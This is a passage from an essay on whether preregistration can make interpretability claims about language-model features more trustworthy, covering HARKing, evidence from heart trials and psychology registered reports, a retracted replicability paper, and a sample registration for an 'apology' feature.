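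Shared biases are the hardest to remove, because blinding doesn't change the theories people hold in common about what a network is likely to represent. In a small test by Paulo and Belrose, two people's intruder scores for 40 features had a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that people find the same features easy, but the correlation would also be high if both people relied on the same misleading clues. A near-miss negative or an intervention could expose a shared mistake that more blinded judges would miss, because the results of these tests depend on the network.

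## Does preregistration help?

A near-miss negative or an intervention can expose a wrong label, but only if the researcher accepts the result as a failure. Someone who expects a feature to fire on apologies, and finds that it also fires on condolences, can rename it "expressions of regret" and report a success. Preregistration makes this harder because the researcher records the hypothesis, the test and what would count as failure before seeing the results, usually on a website that dates the document.

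### Hypotheses formed after the results

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", to describe presenting a hypothesis written to fit the results as if it had come first. Researchers revise their ideas all the time, and there is nothing wrong with that, but HARKing leads readers to think the hypothesis survived a test it could have failed.

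The author may think so too. In the choice blindness experiments, people often later remembered choosing the swapped picture, and a researcher could misremember a prediction in the same way. A dated record guards against such errors as well as dishonesty.

HARKing is especially easy with a large feature dictionary. Suppose a researcher has six texts that contain a lie and six that don't, and each feature has a 50% chance of firing on any given text, for reasons unrelated to lying. A feature named in advance would have a 1 in 4,096 (1/2¹²) chance of firing on all six lies and none of the other texts, so a success would be impressive. But in a dictionary of 16,384 features, about four will do this by chance. The researcher can find one by sorting the dictionary, then write that they had expected it to detect lies. Real features fire less often than this, but the same problem arises. A correction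 for multiple testing would help, but readers can't apply it unless they know how many features the researcher looked at.

Researchers can also choose the measure of success after seeing their results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from predicting how widely social media posts spread. With the same data and the same kind of model, a researcher can report close to 100% accuracy at predicting whether a post will get at least ten reposts, or explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. The first task is much easier because few posts reach ten. Someone who tried both might publish only the first result.

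### Evidence from medicine and psychology

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

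In 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%), depending on whether those 12 included the two that succeeded on their main outcome. That is close to the success rate before 2000.

But other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some rival explanations. For example, the later trials compared treatments with a placebo about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons with other drugs don't explain the drop. But Kaplan and Irvin couldn't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also helped run nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.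 Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the drop.

Cancer research gives some reason to doubt that preregistration helps. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that reports of registered trials favoured the new drug as often as reports of unregistered ones. The paper suggests that investigators may have been quicker to register trials they expected to succeed.

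Psychologists have a stricter version of preregistration called the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the study begins and promises to publish the paper whatever the result. In 2021 Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. They found that 44% of the registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of the ordinary papers. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers each and also found less support for hypotheses in the registered reports. In a check of 12 papers of each kind, only the ordinary papers showed signs of HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known).

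This gap has rival explanations too. Authors with a guarantee of publication may test riskier ideas, and careful authors may be more likely to choose the format. The guarantee also gets failed studies published that their authors might otherwise have left unpublished, and that alone could produce a large gap even if nobody ever changed a hypothesis.

Preregistration without the guarantee looks less effective. Researchers who matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies found almost the same share of positive results in both groups, though the preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116.

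| Research | What the share measures | Registered | Not registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials | Trials with a benefit on the main outcome | 8% | 57% |
| Psychology, registered reports | Papers that support their first hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, preregistration alone | Average share of positive results in a study | 69% | 68% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the one above, because it covers many results per paper, including minor ones. The researchers also counted nearly every test in the studies that weren't preregistered, but only the planned tests in those that were. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the benefit of registered reports comes from the journal's promise to publish whatever the result, which removes the reason to hide a failure.

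### The retraction of a paper on rigour

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) seemed to offer more direct evidence. Four laboratories used large samples, preregistration and open methods, and reported that their discoveries replicated at a high rate. This would have been a considerable achievement, since only 151 of 274 published claims (55.1%) held up when researchers repeated the work in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026).

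The Center for Open Science, whose executive director co-wrote the study, announced that the practices were "indeed associated with high replicability". A more careful university press release, *Social-behavioral findings can be highly replicable* (2023), acknowledged that the laboratories had used all the practices together, so nobody could tell which ones had helped.

Bak-Coleman and Devezer then objected, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, that the project hadn't originally set out to measure replicability. They also found that the project's researchers hadn't preregistered the analyses behind their main claim, although they wrote in their paper that they had. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted that paper in 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. Its reasons included the missing preregistration and the selection of outcomes and analyses "with knowledge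 of the data".

In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the paper for that investigation. The paper also reported preregistrations for its pilot studies, but Hullman could find only a handful. She now doubts that such practices do much to ensure sound research, and worries that some reformers present them as simple rituals.

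The retraction shows that a claim of preregistration gives readers little assurance until someone compares the paper with the record. Critics could make that comparison because the project's files were public. The retraction doesn't show that rigorous practices fail, because the study couldn't have settled whether they work.

### What machine learning has tried

Machine learning researchers have experimented with the stricter format. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* describes a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading conference, where authors submitted a plan without results and reviewers judged the argument and the design. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 papers, on subjects from video generation to playing Atari games, but none has interpretability in its title. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues proposed a second round in 2021 in *The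 pre-registration workshop*, arguing that reviewers usually reward only positive results, so other groups waste time repeating failures they had not heard about.

Hofman and colleagues propose a lighter procedure with two forms and no reviewers. Researchers fill in the first form before training a model, stating the question, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare the model with. They fill in the second when the model is final but before they open the test data, recording the model's settings and any departures from the first form.

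Six doctoral students tried preregistration in 90-minute sessions, predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one plan. One student registered a way of filling in missing answers, later preferred another, and kept to the original because of the preregistration form. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described changing the model and using the test data again. Five of the six saw benefits in preregistration, so evidently people can value the procedure without following it.

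In interpretability, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues preregistered their experiments on how people use a model's formula. Researchers could also preregister tests of claims about a network's internal features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes autoencoders as a source of testable hypotheses about image models. But researchers can propose a testable hypothesis without saying in advance which result would refute it.

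### From a label to a prediction

A vague label gives a researcher little to preregister. Leavitt and Morcos take a hypothesis about whether networks depend on neurons that respond selectively to particular features of the input, and improve it in four steps. The table adapts these steps to make a feature's label, "apologies", more precise.

| Strength | Leavitt and Morcos's hypothesis, in brief | The same step for one label |
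|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function | This feature captures apology |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons | Some texts that activate the feature contain apologies |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons will lower accuracy | Removing the feature will make the model apologise less |
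| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity, unless the network relies more on groups of neurons | Removing the feature will reduce apologies more than removing other features does, unless the model relies on a group of features |

Nobody can refute the first version, because "captures" could mean almost anything. The second makes a prediction, but the researcher will probably find such texts whether or not the model uses the feature. The third predicts the result of an experiment. The fourth also specifies where the effect should appear and what would happen if a rival explanation were true.

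Leavitt and Morcos say that their strong hypothesis separates what is necessary from what is sufficient. But both experiments in it remove something from the network, so they mainly test necessity. To test sufficiency, a researcher would need to amplify the feature and see whether the model apologises where it normally wouldn't.

### A sample registration

A registration for the apology feature could look like this.

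| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Number 4,127 in layer 12, with the exact versions of the model and autoencoder |
| Evidence already seen | The 40 excerpts behind the label, and no activations on the test texts |
| Label | The writer or speaker apologises for something they did |
| Rival label | The word "sorry" |
| Meaning of "fires" | The highest activation in the text exceeds 10% of the highest in the 40 excerpts |
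| Held-out examples | 100 new apologies: 50 with "sorry" and 50 without it, such as "That was my fault" |
| Prediction 1 | The feature fires on at least 80 of them |
| Near-miss negatives | 100 texts: 50 with "sorry" but no apology, such as "a sorry sight", and 50 about someone else's apology, without "sorry" |
| Prediction 2 | The feature fires on at most 20 of them |
| Intervention | The model answers 100 customer complaints normally, then with the feature set to zero, then with each of 19 control features set to zero instead. Blinded raters count the apologies |
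| Prediction 3 | Removing the feature reduces the share of replies with an apology by at least 20 percentage points, and by more than removing any control feature |
| Competing prediction | If the model relies on a group, removing the feature and its five closest neighbours has at least twice the effect of removing it alone, and more than removing any of 19 random groups of six |
| Result that retires the label | Prediction 1 or 2 fails |
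| Result that limits the label | Only prediction 3 fails: the feature is active on apologies, but there is no evidence that the model needs it to apologise |

The rival label, the word "sorry", would fail both activity tests, because a feature for that word would fire on only 50 of the apologies and on 50 of the near misses.

The researcher chooses the thresholds by judgement, but can calculate how likely a feature is to meet them. A feature that really fires on 90% of such apologies would almost always reach 80 out of 100, while one that fires on 70% would do so about 2% of the time. In the intervention, a feature no different from the controls would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest drop.

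If the feature also fires on condolences, the researcher can still propose "expressions of regret", but that is a new label and needs a new registration and new texts.

Some settings are hard to choose in advance. A cutoff of 10% may turn out so low that the feature seems to fire on everything. The researcher could adjust the cutoff on practice texts and record the final value before opening the test texts, as in Hofman and colleagues' second form.

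Registration can't improve a badly designed test. If the researcher had used random web pages instead of near misses, a label that was far too broad could have passed, and registration would have made the result look more trustworthy than it was. Hofman and colleagues similarly warn about registering a poor measure of success.

### Exploration and cheap experiments

Many interpretability researchers browse features without a hypothesis until something surprises them, and a plan written beforehand could keep them from noticing it. One of Hofman's students worried that preregistration would limit creativity. Another thought it would have ruled out an earlier analysis that led to important insights about language models, but then realised that the analysis was exploratory and hadn't needed registering.

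A more serious difficulty is that researchers can quickly run the experiments before registering them. A heart trial takes years, so nobody can run it in secret, register it and run it again, but testing a feature may take minutes. A researcher who tried 20 wrong labels, each with a 5% chance of passing, would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that passed. If they registered only that label and repeated the test on the same texts, it would pass again. The registration date would show only that they wrote the plan before the run they published.

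Researchers can partly answer the first objection by separating exploration from confirmation. They could browse freely, report what they find as exploratory, and register only the few labels that a paper's argument depends on. If the paper makes a claim about a whole dictionary, they could register a test of 50 labels chosen at random and use the share that failed to estimate the failure rate among the untested labels.

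Holding back test data makes it harder for researchers to run a test before registering it. In machine learning competitions, the organisers keep the correct answers secret. That wouldn't work for features, because anyone with the model can compute whether a feature fires on a given text. The organisers would have to hide the texts instead, or use texts that don't exist yet, such as news articles from the month after the registration.

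To test claims about how a model develops in training, a laboratory could hold back some checkpoints or train a new copy after the registration. A new copy is well suited to testing a general prediction, such as that every copy will develop curve detectors. It is less useful for testing a label for feature 4,127, because the new copy may have no matching feature, and that wouldn't show that the label was wrong for the original.

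A second team could also run the test. The first team would hand over the label, the thresholds and the code, and the second would write the texts and publish the result whatever it was. The first team would then gain little from rehearsing in secret, because it would never have seen the texts. It helps that repeating a feature test costs far less than repeating a heart trial. Ideally, people who think the rival label is right would write the near misses.
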